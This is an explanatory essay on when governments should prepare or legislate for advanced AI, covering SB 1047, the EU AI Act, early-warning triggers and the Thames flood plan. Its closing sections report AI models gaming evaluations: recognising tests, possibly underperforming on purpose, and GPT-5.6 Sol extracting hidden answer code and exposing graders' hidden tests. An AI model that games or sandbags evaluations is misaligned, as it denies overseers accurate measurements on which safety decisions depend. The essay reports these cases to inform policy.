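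Winter and Bullock reject a similar argument from some scholars, who say governments should restrict AI now because even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. They reply that restrictions might not reduce the danger, and that AI's benefits could be just as vast, for instance if it prevented a nuclear war. This is a good reply, but it also applies to their own case for spending, because huge stakes do not show that a particular measure would improve the outcome, or by how much.

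A better way to limit spending is to compare each additional dollar with the benefit it would add. In the original example, with a probability of 20 per cent, the government spends 2 on preparation and does much better than by waiting. Suppose it could spend another 2 to raise the trigger's hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9. The improvement would be worth only 1.2, so the extra money would be better spent on something else. An official could still truthfully defend the whole budget by saying that the larger programme would be far better than waiting.

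## What can go wrong if a government commits too early?

In the previous section's worked example, a benefit adopted too early did 30 units of harm if mass displacement never came. That number covers several problems. A government can aim a rule at the wrong thing, or have difficulty changing one that is out of date. It can use up money, staff time and political support on a scenario that never happens, and the measure can do damage in the scenario that happens instead.

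### Aiming at the wrong thing

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. It would have required developers to protect these models against theft, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 calculations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

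Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon gave his objection some support. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to leading closed models. It reported a training cost of $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Winter and Bullock conclude that the $100 million threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months.

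The reported figure covers less than many people assumed. DeepSeek (2024) multiplied the 2.788 million hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is an estimate of rent, not the price of the chips. About 96 per cent of those hours went on the main training run, and the rest on teaching the model to handle longer texts and on final adjustments. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, as well as the additional training that produced R1.

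Test runs can use a lot of computing power. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes a test of four values of one training setting, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comparison took almost 37,000 chip-hours. The paper reports how long development took because a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources a model requires.

For SB 1047, though, DeepSeek's narrow figure is close to the relevant one, because the bill counted the market price of the computing power used to train a model, not the developer's whole research budget. V3 would have reached the bill's $100 million threshold only if chips had rented for about $36 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 calculations, about 3 per cent of the bill's separate computing threshold.

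Because a model had to exceed both the compute limit and the dollar limit, cheaper computing would also have narrowed the law's coverage. At DeepSeek's cost per calculation, 10^26 calculations would cost about $190 million. If that cost halved, a developer could pass the compute limit for about $95 million, and the law would not apply. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute limit, but the dollar limit would have changed only with inflation.

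The law might still have been useful, because the richest developers could have spent more than $100 million on their newest models, which it would have covered. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the dollar limit to reassure start-ups. But the limit made the law depend on the assumption that dangerous models would remain expensive.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an older example of a law aimed at one version of a technology. Record companies feared digital audio tape because a digital copy of a copy sounds as good as the original. DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act* notes that they considered it an existential threat. The Act made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay royalties and build in a system that controlled copying from copies.

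Few consumers bought the recorders. By the late 1990s people were copying music onto computers as MP3 files, which take up about a twelfth of the space. When Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music, the record companies sued to make it comply with the Act, and lost. O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, explained that the Act covered devices that copy from a "digital musical recording", such as a compact disc. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which did not meet the definition because it also holds other programs.

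Winter and Bullock cite the Act as an attempt to anticipate technology, and one that the personal computer made obsolete almost at once. According to the judgment, however, Congress knew that computers could copy music and deliberately left them out because copying music was not their primary purpose. This suggests that legislators saw the technology that would defeat the law but misjudged how people would use it.

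### Rules that are hard to change

A badly aimed rule does less harm if officials can correct it quickly. For this reason, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission amend some parts through delegated acts, which don't require a new law. The EU's legislators must pass a new law to change the other parts.

| Part of the AI Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
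| Threshold of 10^25 training calculations, above which the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" | Delegated act |
| Which models below the threshold face the same duties | The Commission can designate them individually |
| Annexes that identify high-risk uses | Updates over time |
| Technical standards and the code of practice | Revision outside the Act |
| List of prohibited practices | New legislation |
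| The decision to regulate models, not the companies that make them | New legislation |

The EU's threshold could have gone wrong in the same way as California's, since DeepSeek-V3 falls below it too. But according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, its number of users or the tools it can use. California's agency would have had no comparable way around the $100 million limit.

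The fixed parts cause more trouble. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the Act's rules for frontier AI apply to "models", not to AI systems in general. Winter and Bullock note that when a company trains an existing model further, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with the full set of duties or another version of the old one. A law that regulated companies would avoid that question, but it would have to define which companies it covers.

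Governments can also commit too early to the idea that a system has an "intended purpose" set by its provider. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls reliance on this idea a foundational flaw for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. The criticism is strongest for general-purpose agents. If an agent can use a browser, write software and spend money, a regulator can learn little from its stated purpose about what might go wrong. An agent that only books train tickets still has a clear purpose, even if nobody can list its steps in advance.

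Leaving everything flexible would not solve the problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* accepts that rules must be specific to mean anything. Companies also need to know whether a law covers them before they spend money on a model. And officials may not use flexible powers well. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one. It suggests that discretion may still be better than naming the evidence in advance. That is reasonable if officials watch the technology closely, but discretion makes the rule less predictable.

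By 2026 the EU had to amend the Act itself. According to the text of the amending law, published by the Council of the European Union, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards had arrived late and national authorities had been slow to set up their systems. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators can therefore change even the fixed parts of the Act, but companies that prepared early had already paid to meet the original dates.

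### A promise not to regulate

A government can also commit too early to deregulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Its supporters had a serious case. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and a start-up with ten employees cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. AI products cross state borders, so a large state such as California can in effect set policy for the whole country. Supporters also feared that conflicting laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. They could have cited SB 1047 as an example of a law that a state might pass in good faith and regret within a year.

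The main weakness of the moratorium on state AI laws was its ten-year length. It would have run until about 2035, and Congress had no national AI law ready to replace the state laws the moratorium would have blocked. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball guesses that AI systems with qualitatively new abilities, such as learning from experience, will first appear between 2029 and 2035. If he is right, the ban would have covered the whole period in which states were most likely to need new rules. Congress could have repealed it, but only by passing another law, probably against the opposition of companies that had come to rely on the ban.

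Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise over its length and exceptions collapsed. A shorter ban would have been easier to defend, especially if it ended when a federal law took effect or still allowed states to demand safety reports. In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same aim by executive order when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That order is a smaller commitment because a later president can revoke it in a day.

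Ball's own record shows how someone can hold off on regulation without promising to do so for a fixed period. He opposed SB 1047 because he was not confident enough about when AI would pose catastrophic risks, or what form they would take. But he said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and correct mistakes. OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that this had happened. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* records that a year later he supported SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

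SB 1047 would have fixed its dollar limit in statute, but the agency could have replaced its compute thresholds from 2027, so Ball is only partly right to claim that the thresholds would have been fixed too. His broader point, that every law locks in assumptions made by particular people at a particular time, also applies to a ban on laws.

### Money and attention spent on the wrong scenario

Preparation is usually a smaller commitment than adoption, but a government can prepare for the wrong thing. Britain planned for influenza and then faced COVID-19, as the first section described. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry led by Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

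Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. The government therefore had little reason to prepare mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or quarantine, and had to improvise all three in 2020. Asking people to stay at home when they felt ill was not enough, because people without symptoms also spread COVID-19. The inquiry found that the government practically abandoned the strategy as soon as the pandemic began.

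The inquiry faulted officials for neglecting other diseases, not for putting influenza first, since an influenza pandemic was a real danger. A government can reasonably prepare most for the scenario it considers most likely, but it should check which preparations would still work in the next most likely one. Hospitals need masks and trained nurses whether the epidemic is influenza or another disease, but a plan that assumes the virus cannot be contained is useful only if that assumption is true.

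Before COVID-19, the British government prepared to leave the European Union without a deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this work drew staff and resources away from pandemic planning, although some of it also improved readiness for other emergencies. Britain then left with a withdrawal agreement, so the no-deal exit that officials had prepared for did not happen.

A finance ministry can find more money within weeks, but it cannot quickly find more people who know how to run a crisis. If the same forty officials must plan for mass unemployment, an out-of-control AI model and a pandemic, a new plan for one delays planning for the other two. Purchases can also be wasted. In 2009, several European governments ordered more influenza vaccine than people wanted. These problems weaken Winter and Bullock's argument that governments should hardly worry about what AI preparations cost.

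Political support is harder to measure. A government that raises taxes for an AI emergency that never comes may find voters less willing to believe the next warning. The defeat of SB 1047 is a mild counterexample, because support for regulation in California survived it. Legislators passed the narrower SB 53 a year later, with the backing of at least one prominent opponent of the earlier bill. But SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody had to pay for it. An expensive measure that proved unnecessary might have left more resentment.

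### Damage in the scenario that arrives

A measure that is well designed for one scenario can be harmful in another. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. They argue that strict regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, so countries burned more fossil fuel, and that the air pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Other factors also make nuclear power expensive, so the number is open to dispute. But the example shows how a precaution against a rare accident can cause continuous harm that few people connect with it.

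In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but people and organisations take decades to change how they work, which leaves time to find and correct problems. In their view, drastic measures against superintelligence would address an unlikely danger and make ordinary dangers worse.

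"AI as Normal Technology" is most critical of nonproliferation, meaning measures that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. If AI is a normal technology, such measures could increase risk. With only a few approved models, thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies would build their systems on the same ones, so a flaw in one model could affect many of them at once. A few companies would gain more power over everyone else. Programmers would lose access to AI that could help them find and repair weaknesses in their software, while a criminal gang or a foreign spy agency might still obtain a stolen copy.

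Restrictions also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A licensing office that can watch five companies spending $100 million each on a model would need far more intrusive powers to watch everyone who can spend $5 million. If the restriction failed, society would have few defences against the dangerous capability, because it had relied on restricting access.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They favour research into defences, transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and competition among many developers. They doubt that officials can decide what to do by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to base an estimate on. They also warn against a compromise between the two views of AI, because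 a weaker restriction might fail to prevent a catastrophe and still concentrate power.

The main reply is that resilience works only if society survives the first failure. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack and workers can find new jobs after a badly managed change, but a society cannot recover from an engineered disease or a loss of control over AI if the first case is bad enough. People who expect superintelligence within a few years, such as those at the AI Futures Project, also doubt there will be decades to correct mistakes.

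Resilience is the better defence against frequent, limited harms, such as fraud or ordinary hacking, because attackers will eventually obtain the tools anyway. Restricting access is easier to justify if a single use could kill millions and few people already have the capability. Even then, a government can reduce the damage if it turns out to be wrong. For example, it could let software maintainers and hospitals use a new model three months before anyone else, so that they can strengthen their defences while access is restricted. This would be much easier to undo than a permanent licensing system.

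### Which mistake costs more?

People who favour early action often argue that preparing too little for AGI would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If AI transformed society in the early 2030s, before governments were ready, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators would have to improvise, and a better-prepared country might take the lead. If the transformation came only in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s would have paid early for testing facilities, experts and monitoring, all of which would still be useful.

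Rules introduced too soon favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, over new competitors. Barriers to open models could leave a few laboratories in control, and limits on current tools could hold back AI that defends computer networks. These harms are easy to overlook because they build up slowly and are spread across many people.

Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different measures. Those who favor acting early assume that an unnecessary commitment wastes money on preparation, while those who oppose it are mostly concerned with rules already in force. In the formula from the previous section, an unnecessary testing laboratory costs *k*, the price of preparing, but an unnecessary restriction causes *H*, the harm a measure does in the wrong scenario. So a greater fear of being unprepared is a much stronger reason to build the laboratory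 than to impose the restriction.

Sarma and colleagues apply this narrower argument to dangerous capabilities. They would base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building a testing system too early. But they also draw on Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a capability shown in a laboratory does not necessarily give attackers an advantage in the real world. A model might describe every step of making a pathogen and still be little help to someone who cannot grow it. An official who wants to restrict such a model should therefore ask what else an attacker would need.

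The two camps have since found some agreement on policy. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. They still disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people and how quickly it would change the world. But they agreed that governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. A minister who cannot tell which camp is right could begin with those measures and would need a stronger reason to restrict access to AI.

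## What does waiting cost, and how early must a trigger fire?

Waiting for clear evidence would let a government avoid most of the mistakes described in the previous section. But a measure takes time to put in place, and AI keeps changing in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

The first section introduced the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says it may be too late to reduce the risk at all after a sudden leap in capability.

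The 2025 edition describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Under an early-warning system, new evidence of a risk triggers a specific safeguard. Other frameworks require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The approaches differ most when evidence is missing, because an early-warning system leaves a model that nobody has tested properly on sale, while the other frameworks prevent its release. The second approach is therefore safer if progress is fast, but has greater drawbacks if progress is gradual.

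Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence improves, and some of it is getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Accidents provide stronger evidence, but only after the harm is done.

A demand for strong evidence can also be a delaying tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which such demands helped to delay regulation and protect the industry. AI differs in that researchers still disagree about many of its dangers, whereas the link between smoking and lung cancer was well established by 1965, so someone who asks for more evidence about AI may simply be unconvinced. The paper proposes that the first AI rules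 should produce evidence by helping governments to identify and study risks, and it lists 15 regulatory goals for doing so. This remedy does not depend on anyone's motives, and a sceptic who expects the evidence to be reassuring has good reason to support it too.

### Four delays

The first section counted lead time from the decision to act. To set a trigger, a planner has to count from the earlier point when the world changes, because officials must first notice the change and agree on what it means. They then need to get legal authority and deliver the measure. The full lead time is the sum of the time these four steps take.

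Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will come too late if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting.

People can take much longer to agree about a change than to detect it. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which underestimated solar power for more than a decade. It repeatedly predicted that growth would level off, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year, a rate that makes an industry nine times as large in ten years. Better data would not have helped much, because the mistake was in the forecasters' expectations about future growth.

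Getting legal authority can take weeks or years. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion pandemic relief law within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force more than three years later, and its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until more than six and a half years after the proposal. Congress could move quickly because almost all its members saw the same emergency. A legislature that is still arguing about whether AI is dangerous will probably move at closer to the European pace.

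An agency that already has legal powers does not have to wait for a statute, but it still has to write a rule and may not finish, as happened with the abandoned US reporting rule for AI developers.

Delivery can take years because it includes hiring people, writing software and setting up secure places to test models. Unemployment insurance in 2020 is a case where a government got authority quickly but could not deliver.

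### Unemployment insurance in 2020

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance system. In one week in late March 2020, about three million people filed new claims, more than ten times as many as the week before. The relief law added $600 a week to every benefit, extended payments for people who had used up their insurance, and covered self-employed workers, whom the states had never insured.

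Congress chose a flat $600 largely because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

Congress took two weeks to authorise the money, but some states needed months to pay it properly. Anthropic, drawing on a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US federal auditor, says many states' ageing systems were overwhelmed by the claims, took months to put the emergency extensions into effect, and made billions of dollars of improper payments. The auditor has since estimated that fraud alone cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. People whose payments were delayed could receive back payments later, but their rent was due in the meantime.

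The delays and the fraud both happened because agencies could not check identities quickly. They had to either pay at once, and pay some criminals, or check each claim by hand and make honest people wait. Anthropic wants systems that verify identity immediately and compare claims across states, which would reduce both problems. Such systems are much easier to install and test when there are few claims.

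By June 2026, six years after this failure, many states had still not replaced their old systems, even though almost nobody opposed the upgrade in principle. Countries without a benefit system would have more to build, and Anthropic notes that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection coverage.

The pandemic was an unusually sudden shock. Job losses from AI might build up over several years, which would give agencies more time to process claims. But the losses might also last longer, so officials could not rely on a recovery to clear the backlog.

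### How much AI can change during a legislative process

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in those two years and becomes 64 times as long. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and becomes about 11 times as long. If AI systems can complete one-hour tasks when the bill is introduced, then when the law passes their successors can complete 64-hour tasks (eight working days) in the first case and tasks of about 11 hours in the second.

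Both rates come from published measurements. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster since 2024, and both Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months in 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

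A time horizon 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the job losses or danger, partly because firms may take years to use a new capability. The effects could also come in jumps. If a bank needs AI to run a whole process without help, lengthening the time horizon from one hour to ten might change nothing, while going from ten to twenty might let the bank automate the process. The arithmetic shows how outdated a bill's assumptions about AI may be by the time it passes, but not how much society will have changed.

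### Setting the trigger

If a measure must work by a certain date, its trigger has to fire at least one full lead time before that date. For an indicator that grows at a steady rate, a planner can turn this rule into a trigger level:

Trigger level = level at which the measure is needed ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

*L* is the full lead time and *d* is the doubling time, both in months. Suppose a government wants a compulsory waiting period for new models, like the one Amodei proposes, to be in force when AI can complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. The delays in this table are invented.

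| | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the change | 3 months | 1 month |
| Agreeing on what it means | 5 months | 1 month |
| Obtaining authority | 10 months | 1 month |
| Delivering the measure | 6 months | 3 months |
| Full lead time | 24 months | 6 months |
| Trigger level if the horizon doubles every four months | 2.6 hours | 59 hours |
| Trigger level if it doubles every seven months | 15.5 hours | 92 hours |

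The prepared government has already required developers to report their test results, agreed on how to interpret them, passed a law that a minister can activate, and hired most of the inspectors. It can therefore wait until AI is much closer to the dangerous level. An unprepared government that expects METR's measurement to double every four months has already missed its trigger, because the measurement had reached 12 hours by February 2026.

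A long lead time also makes the signal less reliable. To get from 2.6 hours to 167, the horizon has to double six more times, and progress could stall at any point. If each doubling had a 90 per cent chance of happening, the horizon would reach 167 hours only 53 per cent of the time, so almost half the alarms would be false. From 59 hours it needs only one and a half more doublings, which have about an 85 per cent chance of happening. Preparation thus lets the government act on better evidence, which eases the dilemma without requiring more accurate forecasts.

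The unprepared government also has to guess the doubling time. If it plans for four months and the true figure is seven, its waiting period will be ready 18 months early. If it plans for seven months and the true figure is four, the waiting period will be ready about ten months late. As in the previous section, which mistake is worse depends on the measure.

Preparation cannot shorten every delay. Capital accounts take years to grow however well a government runs them, so with measures like these it must either act on weak evidence or accept that they may come too late.

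### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood planners have dealt with long lead times for decades. In one of their methods, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, they first ask under what conditions each existing defence will stop being good enough, for example after a certain rise in sea level. They use climate scenarios to estimate a range of dates for when this might happen. They then list the measures that could take over from each defence and link them in sequence to map possible routes. They follow one route, monitor conditions, and switch if necessary. They have to choose the next measure early enough to finish building it before the old defence fails.

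London's 2012 flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses this approach. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, closes when a dangerously high tide is coming. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, how many people live in the area, and public attitudes to flooding. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the walls have to reach the same heights sooner.

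The first full review changed several dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains.

| Step | Original plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time for raising defences downstream of the barrier | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Downstream defences raised | 2040 | 2040 |
| Upstream defences raised | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
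| Chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years because it expected the barrier to close more often. Engineers can close the barrier no more than about 50 times a year on average, because they need time for maintenance, and higher walls upstream let them leave it open for more tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible futures, combining sea-level rise, storm surges and tidal cycles that last several years. The agency based the new deadline on the model's results and newer climate data.

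The choice about the barrier moved earlier for a different reason. London still needed the chosen option by 2070, but the agency decided that planning and approval would take longer, so it allowed 30 years between choosing and finishing instead of 20. Planning for the downstream defences also has to start earlier, between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. A decision can therefore become urgent because planners learn that their own procedures take longer than they thought, even if the danger has not changed.

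The Environment Agency has not yet chosen among seven options for the Thames Barrier, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says the agency will need rights to the land for every option until it decides. Holding those rights is expensive because land near London is in great demand, but without them a builder could put houses on the only suitable site.

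The barrier's record also shows why planners rely on projections as well as events. It closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, which equals the long-term limit, but five times or fewer in most years. A trigger based on one year's closures would have given a false alarm. Yet by 2020 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, although the sea had been rising for a century. A planner who waited for a clear trend in closures could have started raising the walls too late.

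The dates may be about to change again. The Environment Agency published a summary of its next monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. Later that month, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that London will need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, a 30-year lead time would have required a choice in 2020. Because that year has passed, the agency would have to build faster or find a temporary way to hold back the water.

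### Where AI is harder than the sea

Sea level changes slowly enough for a review every five years. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, or less than two centimetres in five years. Over five years, an AI time horizon that doubled every seven months would become about 380 times as long. Officials who reviewed AI only every five years, as the Environment Agency does with the estuary, would miss most of the important changes.

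The sea is also easier to measure than AI. Tide gauge records at Southend go back to 1911, and engineers know how high the water must rise to flow over a particular wall. No one knows when AI will begin to displace workers on a large scale or escape its developers' control. AI test results can also mislead, because some models behave differently when they detect a test and companies can choose which results to publish.

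Even a long and accurate record can mislead. From 1911 to 2018, the sea at Southend rose by only 1.4 millimetres a year, so a planner who used the full record would have expected less than half the recent rate. AI planners must likewise choose between METR's seven-month doubling time for the years since 2019 and the faster estimates for the years since 2024. The Environment Agency plans for the highest official projection and tests its plan against others. A government could similarly prepare for four-month doublings in AI and check every few months whether they are still happening. If the calculation shows that a trigger should already have fired, the government can still shorten the remaining delays or choose a simpler measure it can deliver in time.

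## What can serve as a trigger?

The trigger levels in the previous section assume that officials can read the indicator accurately. If a test overstates what AI can do, the trigger fires too soon, and if a company can choose the figures, the trigger may never fire.

A good indicator has to change early enough for the policy to take effect by the time it is needed. It also has to distinguish the scenario from others that call for a different response. Someone independent has to measure it often, and people who gain or lose from the trigger must not be able to manipulate it easily.

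| Candidate | Early enough? | Separates scenarios? | Frequent, independent measurement? | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Poorly | No, developers report it | Fairly |
| Capability tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Time horizon | Yes | Partly | Independent but irregular | Less so as models learn to cheat |
| AI R&D automation | Yes | Well, for AI-accelerated research | Frequent, but mostly by the companies | No |
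| Unemployment | No | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Seldom | Partly | No | No, companies can stay quiet |

None of the six indicators passes every test. AI companies produce or can influence most of the early ones. A statistics office publishes the unemployment rate every month, but the rate changes late.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Legislators like it as a trigger because a developer knows roughly, before training starts, how much a model will need, and because a large training run takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide.

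| Law | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 calculations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
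| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

METR's summary of rules for frontier developers also includes an Illinois measure, SB 315. In the three laws above, a company that crosses the compute threshold has to test, publish and report, but it can still train and sell the model. Compute is a suitable trigger for these duties because a false alarm only causes some unnecessary paperwork.

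Training compute would be a poor trigger for a slowdown, because capability can rise without more of it. If software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today will take only 10^25 in about 15 months. The later model would be just as capable but would fall well below the California and New York thresholds.

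Models can also improve by doing more calculation when people use them. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and the laws do not count that work as training. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

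A regulator who watched only training compute would probably have missed the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress. METR worked with the company's internal data and staff for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason.

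### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory experiment. This is closer to what a security official needs to know than compute is, but a test can go out of date quickly.

MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best-known language model scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report that many frontier models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes between them, a condition researchers call saturation. A trigger set at 80 per cent would have fired years ago, and one set at 92 would depend on differences too small to mean much.

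Newer tests can saturate even faster. CORE-Bench checks whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The unprepared government in the previous section needed 24 months to bring a waiting period into force, so the test would have stopped being informative before the measure was ready.

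Scores can also mislead because questions leak into training data. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option from the MMLU benchmark 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions. Companies can also choose which version of a model to submit. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

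These companies wanted high scores because high scores attract customers. If a high score activated a restriction, they would have a reason to prefer low scores. A developer could test a model with poor instructions or too little time, then truthfully report that it failed.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test (see the previous section), so a model could hide an ability. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it observed the model reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for this, as OpenAI allowed METR to do, but this works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

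Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, secret question sets under strict access controls, and tasks that a computer generates during the test. They want this work kept outside the frontier laboratories. These precautions slow saturation and leakage but do little about a model that deliberately underperforms.

For security triggers, one verified success should count for more than several failures. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can do so, provided the testers rule out a leaked answer, but one that fails may lack the ability, or may have had bad tools, refused the task or concealed what it could do. A trigger that averages the results of five testers could miss a danger that one of them has already demonstrated.

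### Time horizons

In principle, time horizons have no ceiling, unlike scores on an ordinary exam, because testers can always add longer tasks. But long tasks are expensive to build. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has already reached at least 16 hours, the top of the range METR can measure reliably.

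Another weakness is that models can cheat on tests. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work.

| How METR treats cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
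|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The middle interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

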